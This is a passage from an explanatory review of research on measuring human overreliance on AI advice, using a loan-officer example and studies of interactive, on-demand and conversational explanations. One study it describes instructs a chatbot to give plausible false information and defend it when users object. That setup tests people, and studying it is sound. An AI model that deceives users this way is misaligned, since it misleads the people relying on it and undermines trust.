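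Highlighting raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant, and did not significantly change RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not simply switched more often, since that would also have lowered RSR. They may be right, but the data don't establish it, because greater willingness to switch alone would have lowered RSR by about nine points, and the published test result means the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of ten points to a rise of five. A direct test would check whether highlighting increased switching more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

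Adding RAIR and RSR gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A bank might weigh them differently, because approving a loan that is never repaid may cost it more than refusing a good customer. It is therefore best to report both figures and use the sum only to check whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

### Too few errors, or too many

The officer's RSR depends on four applications, so each one moves it by 25 percentage points. Even if she had a 50% chance of keeping each right answer, she would keep no more than one of the four about 31% of the time, so her score of 0.25 is weak evidence of how she would do on the next hundred applications.

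Some participants' scores can't be calculated. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, three of the eight requests came with wrong advice. Suppose people have a 60% chance of judging each of those requests correctly on their own. About 6% will get all three wrong, so they will have no correct answers that the wrong advice could change, and calculating their RSR would mean dividing by zero. This will happen more often if the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people. If researchers drop these participants, they lose some of the people who are worst at the task. Calculating RAIR can likewise exclude the best ones, who made no mistakes that the AI's advice could correct. Analysing all the individual decisions together avoids much of this problem, if the analysis allows for differences between people and between cases.

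An explanation can also change which cases count toward RAIR, which only covers those where the officer was first wrong. If she learns something from an explanation early in the session, she may get later applications right on her first try, which excludes them from RAIR. So even if a what-if tool taught her a great deal, RAIR might reflect little of that learning.

In a short test, a participant can also be more accurate than the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven. Someone who accepts seven recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of outperforming the AI. Averaging over many participants reduces this problem, but claims about individual users remain risky.

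Researchers can include more wrong advice to get more errors to study, but this makes the AI unrealistically inaccurate. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. They didn't give participants a figure for its accuracy. People who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be with the original system, so the experiment could underestimate how much people overrely on it.

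Changing the AI's error rate can also turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. Suppose the loan officer judges 84 applications and the AI is wrong on half of them. If she disagrees and switches at the same rates as before, she corrects 15 mistakes and gives up 21 right answers. Her accuracy falls from 62% to 55%, although her RAIR and RSR are the same as when the AI improved her accuracy. A result about accuracy therefore applies only to AI systems with a similar error rate.

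### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual way of judging reliance. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. But many of their individual mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much.

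Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. In each case, this decision-maker chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two answers differ. The person overrelies if this level is higher than the rational decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower.

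The loan officer's *rational baseline* is 70%, the higher of the scores she would get by always following the AI (70%) or always following her own first answer (60%). The *rational benchmark* is the best score that anyone could achieve by choosing between the two answers case by case. If the applications contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90%, because she and the AI are both wrong on only two applications. To reach it, she would follow the AI in six of the ten disagreements.

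She followed it in eight. The best she could have done at that rate was to accept all six pieces of right advice and only two of the wrong ones, for a score of 80%. Her actual score was 70%. Guo and colleagues divide her shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 20 points here:

- *Reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely, is (90 − 80) ÷ 20 = 0.5.
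- *Discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases, is (80 − 70) ÷ 20 = 0.5.

So even if the bank persuaded her to follow the AI at the ideal rate, half of her shortfall would remain unless she also got better at choosing when to follow it.

The result depends heavily on how much the applications help an officer tell right advice from wrong. If they don't help at all, a rational officer would follow the AI in all ten disagreements, because it is right in six of them. The real officer followed it in eight, which would then count as underreliance. (The two losses can't be calculated in this case, because the benchmark is no higher than the baseline.) Before criticising someone for accepting wrong advice, a researcher should check whether that person could have recognised it as wrong.

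Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no measurable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Marking which answers were doubtful might therefore have helped more than a general warning to trust the AI less.

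Lai and Tan ran another experiment, using hotel reviews and an AI that was consistently better than people. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by also using her own judgement, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

In the last, an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The image-classification data show much the same pattern. Deciding first seems to bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

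For these reanalyses, Guo and colleagues mainly used a benchmark in which a rational person could have foreseen the actual outcomes. This exaggerates what anyone could achieve and probably inflates the discrimination loss, but they report that their conclusions held with a more cautious benchmark. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it would need changes for tasks such as setting a loan amount, where people might choose a figure between the two.

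### One officer, several overreliance rates

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Ten judged reliance by whether the final decision was right, ten used RAIR and RSR or something close to them, and two examined whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, with 16 studies reporting it. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate, but the definitions vary. Applied to the officer's 20 decisions, they can give very different results:

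| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 5/6 | 83% |
| Share of right first answers given up when the AI was wrong (1 − RSR) | 3/4 | 75% |
| Right first answers given up, as a share of all initial disagreements | 3/10 | 30% |
| Agreement fraction minus the AI's accuracy | 90% − 70% | 20 points too high |
| Reliance level minus the rational level, if every disagreement can be settled | 80% − 60% | 20 points too high |

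The 30% figure uses a formula from the appendix of the review, which gives the officer a lower overreliance rate if she makes more initial mistakes on applications that the AI got right. If she had initially been wrong on 12 of those applications instead of 6, there would have been 16 disagreements and her rate would have fallen to 19%, even though the AI would have misled her just as often. The 20-point excess over the AI's accuracy is based on the definition that Schoeffer and colleagues use, under which people overrely if the share of advice they follow is larger than the share that is correct.

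Twenty of the 22 studies used two-stage designs, at least in part, and 20 recruited people without relevant expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Raees and Papangelis left out papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably measures overreliance less carefully than these studies do. They also note that few researchers have studied reliance in systems that let users manipulate or contest the AI's help. It is therefore unclear how well the usual measures work for such systems.

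### Why not just ask people whether they trust the AI?

A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than an experiment with planted errors, but it predicts behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more trust in an AI system and more willingness to rely on it followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The rest may partly reflect time pressure and people's confidence in their own judgement.

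A questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people followed advice would still not measure overreliance, because some of that advice is right. In the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and the two relationships were about equally strong (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). Trust was associated with accepting more advice, whether right or wrong, and did not indicate whether someone could tell the difference.

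Trust ratings also don't always reflect changes in behaviour. In the same experiment, highlighting words made people accept correct advice more often, but their average trust barely changed. An officer can reasonably trust an AI that is correct 95% of the time and still accept all its errors.

### Looking for overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

Overreliance on a chatbot is harder to measure, because a conversation may have no single piece of advice to accept or reject. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in how people used the mouse and keyboard. They had 77 people rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend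 it if anyone objected.

For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in a person's work. For the ranking, it was how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it, rescaled so that the group's scores ran from 0 to 1. A person who scored 0 on the ranking therefore overrelied the least in the group, but the chatbot may still have misled her.

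Software recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar segments by computer, and compared the overreliance scores of the people in each group. Five patterns stood out:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
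- **Reading first.** People with low scores often began the summary or the trip by reading the task closely.
- **Going back and forth.** When ranking items, people with high scores kept returning to the chatbot, up to three or four times in ten seconds. People with low scores read its answer and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Rough editing.** When summarising, people with high scores scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while people with low scores changed particular words and sentences.
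- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Some people with high scores on the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and accepted it anyway. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me".

The last pattern is the most relevant to conversational explanations because it suggests that asking follow-up questions doesn't always protect people from wrong answers. But it appeared in only nine people, on one task, with a chatbot instructed never to back down.

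The link between copying and overreliance is partly built into the scoring, because anyone who pastes a paragraph with three planted errors into their itinerary has three errors in their work unless they remove them. The scores may also depend on how much people wrote, since a short summary has less room for errors than a long one. Every segment received the person's score for the whole task, so the data can't show that people were overrelying at the moment they copied something.

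Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. For now, recordings like these are most useful when researchers also plant errors in the AI's advice. If a loan officer accepts the AI's incorrect refusal of a loan, the recording can show whether she tested it with the what-if tool first or never opened the tool.

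## Do sliders, what-if tools and on-demand explanations increase overreliance?

To test whether interactive explanations increase overreliance, researchers have to randomly assign people to a static or an interactive explanation, give both groups the same AI advice, and count how often each group accepts wrong advice. One large experiment of this kind found no significant difference, but it also found signs of another harm that counting accepted errors would not detect.

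Some studies measure overconfidence rather than overreliance, and a review by Bertrand and colleagues found that the results conflict. Even consistent results would not show whether interactive explanations increase overreliance, because an overconfident officer may either accept bad advice or overrule good advice. If a what-if tool led some officers to accept more advice and others to overrule more, average overreliance might not change, even if everyone made worse decisions.

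### The same AI with static or interactive help

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared the two kinds of explanation on three tasks. In one, people read US defendants' records and predicted whether each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the profession task, they read a short online biography and decided whether it described a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

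The AI was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each feature, so its explanations could show the actual weights rather than an approximation like LIME's.

Liu and colleagues also tested how people handled cases unlike those the AI had learned from. They trained it only on defendants aged at least 25 (26 in the reoffending task) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones (younger defendants or shorter biographies).

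| Task | AI alone, familiar / unfamiliar | People alone, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% / 55.0% | 60.9% / 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% / 56.1% | 60.0% / 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% / 76.6% | 63.5% / 68.4% |

People with static help saw the AI's answer, with colours marking the features that counted for or against it. People with interactive help also saw a table of the weights, and could edit the defendant's details with sliders and menus and watch the prediction change. In the profession task, they could delete words from the biography and choose how many to highlight.

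Before the 20 decisions came a training phase, in which most participants worked through five or six examples and learned the right answer to each. Liu and colleagues varied the help in both phases, which produced six groups:

| Help in training | Help while deciding |
|---|---|
| None (two examples only) | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
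| Interactive | Interactive |

The experiment had 3,888 participants, with 1,296 per task and 216 per group within each task. The groups that had no help while deciding show how often people make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its answers.

### Agreement with wrong advice

In all three tasks, people with interactive help throughout did not agree with the AI's wrong answers significantly more or less often than people with static help throughout, whether the cases were familiar or unfamiliar. Interactive training also made no significant difference when people then decided without help. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive help throughout agreed with wrong answers most often of the six groups, but chance could explain the gap between it and the group with static help throughout.

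Showing people the AI's answer had a clearer effect. It raised agreement with wrong answers in all three tasks, though not in every comparison between groups. With the short biographies, for example, each group that saw the AI's answers agreed with significantly more of its mistakes than each group that did not. In the profession task, getting help while deciding also made people more accurate overall, because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

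In the pretrial task, people agreed with fewer of the AI's mistakes when the defendants were young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people are better at detecting AI errors in unfamiliar cases. But the same drop appeared among people who never saw the AI's answers, so detecting errors can't be the whole explanation. People's own mistakes may overlap less with the AI's when defendants are young.

In the pretrial task, people with interactive help throughout also agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right on familiar cases. Most of the other groups showed the same tendency, but not significantly. Perhaps people and the AI misjudge the same defendants, such as someone with a long record who nevertheless turns up for trial. A what-if tool would not help much with such a defendant, because moving the slider for prior arrests would probably just confirm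 that a long record raises the predicted risk.

### Why this doesn't prove the two are equal

A real difference can be too small for an experiment to detect. The paper shows the agreement rates in a bar chart without giving the differences between them, but the design allows a rough estimate of the smallest difference the experiment could have detected.

The AI was wrong on about 32% of the familiar pretrial cases. Each person saw ten such cases, so a group of 216 people faced about 680 wrong answers. After the statistical correction for comparing six groups, two groups' overreliance rates would have to differ by seven or eight percentage points to be significant, or by about eleven for familiar biographies, where the AI made fewer mistakes. If interactive explanations raised overreliance by that much, the experiment would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

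Smaller differences can matter in practice. If a bank handles 10,000 applications a year and its AI is wrong on 2,000 of them, a five-percentage-point rise in overreliance means 100 more bad decisions. To show that two interfaces are equally safe, researchers would have to name in advance the largest difference they consider harmless, perhaps two percentage points, and run an experiment precise enough to rule out anything larger.

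It is also unclear how many people made real use of the controls. In a pilot with 15 students, participants either left the what-if tool alone or played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues then added a video demonstration and a counter showing how many cases a person had used the tool on. If many people in the main experiment still ignored the tool, the results measure the effect of offering it, and any effect on those who used it would be diluted by those who did not.

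The interactive version also displayed numerical weights that the static version hid. If control made people more willing to accept the AI's output while the weights helped them spot errors, the two effects could have cancelled out.

In both tasks about defendants, people with interactive help throughout were more likely than those with static help to call the assistance useful, although they were no more accurate. There was no such difference in the profession task. The interactive groups also took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7 for the others. If people accept more advice because they like having a say, acceptance should have risen along with perceived usefulness, but it did not rise measurably.

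### More attention to age and race

After the tasks about defendants, Liu and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations chose age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than people who had used static ones. In the reoffending task, they chose race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often.

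Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce human biases. A menu that lets people change a defendant's race and see how the prediction changes draws attention to race, even if the designer didn't intend it to. The researchers had their AI use race and gender to see what people would do with this information, and they advise against including either in a real system.

However, the survey is weak evidence of bias. People took it at the end, so it can't show whether the tool strengthened a view they already held, gave them a new one, or made them more aware of what they were doing. Race was also among the three features most closely correlated with reoffending in the data, which may explain why people chose it but doesn't make it a fair basis for a decision.

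This harm is different from overreliance. Suppose the loan officer learns from a slider that the AI gives older applicants higher estimates. She starts to think of young applicants as risky and refuses one whom the AI had correctly recommended for approval. She has treated the applicant unfairly and rejected good advice, but her overreliance rate hasn't changed, so a study that counted only accepted AI errors would miss the harm.

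In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that users of interactive explanations made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. That would be a sign of underreliance, because in a yes-or-no task a person who wrongly disagrees with the AI has rejected a right answer. But in the detailed results, the difference was not statistically significant, and it came from comparing two groups that had both trained with interactive explanations. Only one group saw the AI's answers while deciding, so the other could not have rejected them. The finding is therefore little help in comparing interactive explanations with static ones.

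### Letting people shape the explanation

A system can also ask people what they consider relevant and adapt its explanations accordingly. *Selective Explanations* tested this with film reviews. An AI judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME identified the ten words that most influenced its judgment. The system greyed out the words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" or "to". To predict these words, it used a small model trained on words that people had marked in ten other reviews.

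In one experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. A control group saw the original explanations. The others first either wrote down the words they found important or said whether they agreed with the words the AI had highlighted.

Giving input did not significantly change overreliance, though the people who wrote down their own words had the highest rate. They supplied only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones like "masterpiece", so the system had little to learn from. People who reacted to the AI's highlights approved about 52. Both groups found the task more mentally demanding than the control group did, but they found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better.

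In a second experiment, 161 new people gave no input. The system instead used the majority view of the earlier participants who had reacted to the AI's highlights. When each person judged a random selection of reviews, the results were much better:

| | Original explanation | Explanation filtered by others' input |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right advice accepted (calculated from the other figures) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
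| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |

People rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They did not report a higher workload.

This is good evidence for filtering explanations, but not for giving users control. The people who overrelied less had no influence on the explanation they saw, so for them it was static.

The comparison also doesn't show that people's own input is useless, because the choice of reviews may explain the disappointing result better than the source of the input. The first experiment used a fixed set of 20 reviews, and most of the mistakes were on just two of them. When the researchers tested explanations filtered by others' input on the same 20 reviews, overreliance did not fall significantly either. Nobody tested people's own input on random reviews. A full test would also need a group that marked words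 and then saw the original explanation, to separate the effect of giving input from the effect of filtering.

On the fixed set of 20 reviews, filtered explanations made people feel they understood the AI better in both experiments, but perceived usefulness and mental demand rose only when people had given their own input. Marking words seems to have caused both increases, though the extra practice may have contributed, since the control group got none.

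Filtering probably helped because it made errors easier to see, which fits the cost-benefit model of overreliance. When the AI was wrong, only 35.9% of the words highlighted in the original explanations supported the right answer. Filtering raised this to 43.5% by removing many of the irrelevant words that had led to the AI's wrong answers.

It also depends on people knowing what matters. Almost anyone can tell that the word "this" doesn't make a review negative, but a new loan officer may not know whether a short time in a job predicts missed payments. If the system greyed out whatever she considered irrelevant, it could hide a good reason for refusing the loan. *Selective Explanations* proposes asking domain experts for input in such cases. It also recommends keeping the greyed-out words visible when people need to know how the AI really works.

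### Explanations on demand

On-demand systems let users decide whether to get help. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people make decisions about job applicants and let them ask for assistance. They compared four kinds of explanation: the AI's reasoning in the particular case, statistics about its training data, a combination of its reasoning in the particular case and its general behaviour, and a hybrid of information about the model and the data.

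Neither accuracy nor overreliance differed significantly between the four. But all of them were on demand, so the study can't show whether people would have overrelied more or less if the same explanations had been on the screen from the start. (Making people ask for advice can also be a form of cognitive forcing, which raises separate questions.)

The study also tested whether curious people use such a system better. It measured need for cognition and two kinds of curiosity, one of them with a questionnaire about how much people seek out and embrace new experiences. None of the three traits significantly affected accuracy or overreliance. People who scored higher on that questionnaire were more confident, which may be why they asked for help less often.

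People who asked for help were less confident than people who did not. Cau and Spano suggest that seeking help may undermine self-confidence, but it is at least as likely that people asked because they were already unsure. Measuring confidence before and after each request would help distinguish these explanations. A fall in confidence could still be a good sign if the person had been too sure of a wrong answer.

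Another analysis by Cau and Spano (2025) found that need for cognition did matter, but only when the AI was wrong and its stated confidence was low. Under those conditions, explanations of the particular case reduced overreliance among people who scored low on the trait and increased it among people who scored high. People who enjoy thinking may come up with reasons why the AI could be right, when one might expect them to use the explanations to check it. Since other studies found little or no effect of the trait, designers should wait for a replication before tailoring explanations to it.

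### Opening the evidence

Users may care more about the evidence behind an AI's answer than about how the AI reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was about to open in Texas. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave a percentage for certainty. Half of the labels were wrong, and they were no more likely to be right when the certainty was high.

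One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's certainty or uncertainty, and a control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click two boxes to open the evidence the model had used. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
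|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on overreliance. The model's stated certainty made more difference. People used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, even though certainty did not predict accuracy in this experiment.

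Little more than half of the people who got an explanation opened every piece of evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't get one. Explanations were assigned at random, so they probably caused the difference. People seem to have treated them as a partial substitute for the evidence. But people who got explanations did not use significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and readers could notice when a quotation didn't support the verdict.

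Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output, whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because it compared different explanations and gave every participant access to the evidence.

Two features of the task may have kept overreliance low. First, participants could choose "Do more research" without having to do any, whereas a loan officer who asks for more documents has to read them. Second, the evidence was one click away, and only three participants never opened any. Warren and colleagues note that when earlier studies linked to sources on other websites, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

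The wording of the task mattered too. In an early version, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The three people who tried it mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI. To make people engage with the AI, the researchers instead asked them to decide whether to use its verdict, and gave them five minutes per claim. The original version might have produced less overreliance because people didn't need the AI.

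### Does checking reduce reliance?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* analyzes this experiment further. People used the AI's verdict in 50% of the decisions where they reported using the evidence and in 64% of the decisions where they did not.

People chose when to use the evidence and may have done so when they already doubted the AI, so reading it may not have made them more critical. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." People who trusted the AI less also reported using the evidence more often. Participants reported their use of the evidence after deciding, so someone who rejected a verdict may have been more likely to name the evidence as the reason.

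A what-if tool could produce an even larger gap without affecting a single decision. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 recommendations. She doubts 50 of them from the start and will accept 40% of those, whatever the tool shows her. She has no doubts about the other 50 and will accept 80%. She opens the tool for most of the doubtful recommendations and few of the others:

| | Doubtful from the start | Not doubtful | Total accepted |
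|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the tool | 40 cases, 16 accepted | 10 cases, 8 accepted | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Did not open it | 10 cases, 4 accepted | 40 cases, 32 accepted | 36 of 50 (72%) |

The tool appears to reduce acceptance by 24 percentage points, although it had no effect. The bias would reverse if the officer opened the tool mainly to find support for advice she already meant to accept. The tool would then appear to make her more dependent on the AI.

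The 14-point gap in the fact-checking experiment has another limitation. It concerns all the AI's verdicts, right and wrong, so it doesn't measure overreliance.

When people choose whether to use a tool, researchers can avoid the resulting bias by deciding at random who gets it and comparing everyone who could use it with everyone who couldn't. This measures the effect of offering the tool, which a bank needs to know before installing it. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers could give everyone the tool and prompt a random half to open it. Suppose the prompt raises the share of cases in which people open the tool from 40% to 70%, and acceptance of wrong advice falls from 50% to 44%. If the prompt worked only by getting people to open the tool, the six-point fall came from the extra 30% of cases, so opening it reduced acceptance in those cases by 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points. That assumption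 is questionable, because a prompt urging the officer to check the AI may make her suspicious even if she never opens the tool. Using a neutral prompt, or opening the tool automatically in a random half of cases, would reduce the problem.

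## Do conversational explanations increase overreliance?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at Delft University of Technology with 306 people. Those who could explore explanations through a dashboard or a chat followed an AI's wrong advice more often than those who got no explanations. A chat with scripted answers was not measurably worse than the dashboard. A chat that used GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, looked worse, but the researchers added it later and tested it on a separate group of people.

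### Why researchers had high hopes for chat

Earlier studies found that people liked conversational explanations and learned from them, but these results do not address overreliance. The studies also differed in who or what answered users' questions.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer program that interprets a typed question, computes an explanation of the AI model and puts it into a reply. Among healthcare workers who tried it on a model that predicts disease, 73% agreed that they would use it over existing systems. Among machine-learning professionals, 85% agreed that it was easier to use.

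*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a chat with a written report as ways to explain an AI's predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions from a list, such as which features mattered most or what would change the prediction, and prepared answers appeared in a chat window. The other group got a report containing all the same answers. Both groups then guessed what the AI would predict for people they had already judged before seeing any explanations.

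The group with the chat did significantly better on this test but did not rate its own understanding any higher. This is the reverse of an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand more than they do. Both groups could read the same answers, so their access to information was closer to equal than in most studies. The chat group may have learned more because they had to think about what to ask, or because a report that shows everything at once is easy to skim.

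Mindlin and colleagues analyzed only 107 of the 200 participants, which is a weakness of the study. They dropped people who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final predictions with "Work Life Balance", a decoy feature that had no influence on the AI. People who cited the decoy may have been careless, but they may also have misunderstood the AI, which is what the study was meant to measure. Removing them could have made the chat's advantage look larger or smaller than it was.

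A user can also predict the AI's decisions without knowing which ones are wrong. For example, a loan officer may be sure that the system will refuse an applicant with large debts but not know whether refusal is the right decision.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, human experts posing as an AI system answered participants' questions. The 120 participants first saw three image-recognition networks give identical answers for five pictures. They had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new pictures, and their only clue was an explanation of which parts of the pictures each network had used. For example, a network that recognises a cat by its head and body is likely to be more accurate than one that relies on the background. Half of the participants then discussed an explanation with an expert, while the rest reread the material for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the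 test.

The explanations came from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that most influenced the network.

| | Right network chosen, before → after | Own understanding (out of 7) | Trust in the explanation method (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
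| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

Conversation clearly helped, but people who discussed LIME still chose the wrong network nearly half the time. Even so, they rated their understanding afterward almost as highly as people who discussed Grad-CAM, and their trust rose by about the same amount. A good conversation seems to have made people feel better informed to a similar degree, however well they could use the explanation.

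The extra trust did no harm in this study because the researchers had picked pictures for which the better networks had more sensible explanations. No one selects an officer's cases this way, so a wrong recommendation may come with a sensible explanation. The officer is also unlikely to be chatting with a human expert.

### The Delft experiment

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants read a profile of each applicant with 11 features, such as income and loan amount, and made a decision. They then saw an AI's prediction and decided again. The AI was right about seven applicants, wrongly rejected two and wrongly approved one. In a pilot, people without AI advice were right about 60% of the time, so following the AI's advice was usually sensible.

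The five groups differed in what accompanied the advice:

- **No explanation.** People saw only the AI's prediction.
- **Dashboard.** Tabs led to five explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, a what-if tool, a path through a decision tree, and a graph of how a chosen feature affects predictions in general.
- **Scripted chat.** People got the same five explanations in a chat window, but used buttons and menus instead of typing.
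- **Evaluative chat.** This was the scripted chat with prompts to look at the three features that the person had called most important in her first decision.
- **GPT-4 chat.** People could type anything. GPT-4 chose among the five explanations and wrote a reply based on the result.

Everyone with explanations had to open at least two of them for each application.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
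|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switch fraction | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four groups that received explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group that received none. They also kept a significantly smaller share of their own right answers when the AI was wrong (RSR). Only the scripted chat significantly raised the share of their own mistakes that people corrected when the AI was right (RAIR). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

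He and colleagues conclude that both the dashboard and the chats caused clear overreliance, and that GPT-4 amplified it.

### How much wrong advice did people accept?

The paper does not list the share of wrong advice that people accepted, but the agreement fraction and accuracy are enough to calculate it. Suppose someone accepts *a* of the seven right recommendations and *b* of the three wrong ones. Her final decisions match the AI's in *a* + *b* cases. They are correct in *a* + (3 − *b*) cases, because rejecting wrong advice in a yes-or-no task always gives the right answer. Subtracting one from the other gives

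*b* = (3 + matches − correct decisions) ÷ 2.

Without explanations, people matched the AI in 7.4 cases and were correct in 6.2, so *b* is (3 + 7.4 − 6.2) ÷ 2 = 2.1, or 70% of the wrong advice. The same calculation for all five groups gives these figures, each of which could be off by up to two percentage points because the published averages are rounded:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
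|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% |
| Evaluative chat | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chat | 87% | 93% |

Explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice more often. The dashboard raised acceptance of right advice by about 11 percentage points and of wrong advice by about 15. Accuracy still rose slightly, because right advice was more than twice as common as wrong advice. People who chatted with GPT-4 accepted wrong advice more often than right advice.

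These percentages come from very few cases. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group saw a total of 183 wrong recommendations and accepted about 15 more than the dashboard group did. Everyone also saw the same three errors. He and colleagues chose two of them because the AI had been highly confident in its wrong answer, so those applicants probably looked like obvious cases to people too. If GPT-4 could explain the wrong recommendation for one of the three profiles especially persuasively, that alone could account for much of the gap.

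### People with no right answer to lose

Unlike these acceptance rates, RSR leaves out mistakes that people had already made on their own, so it can't be calculated for someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI every time. That could easily happen in the Delft study, where each person saw only three wrong recommendations.

Researchers can leave such people out or give them an arbitrary score, such as 50% or zero. He and colleagues define RSR but give no rule for these cases, and neither does Aishwarya (2023). Aishwarya's master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, reports the same experiment before the GPT-4 group was added.

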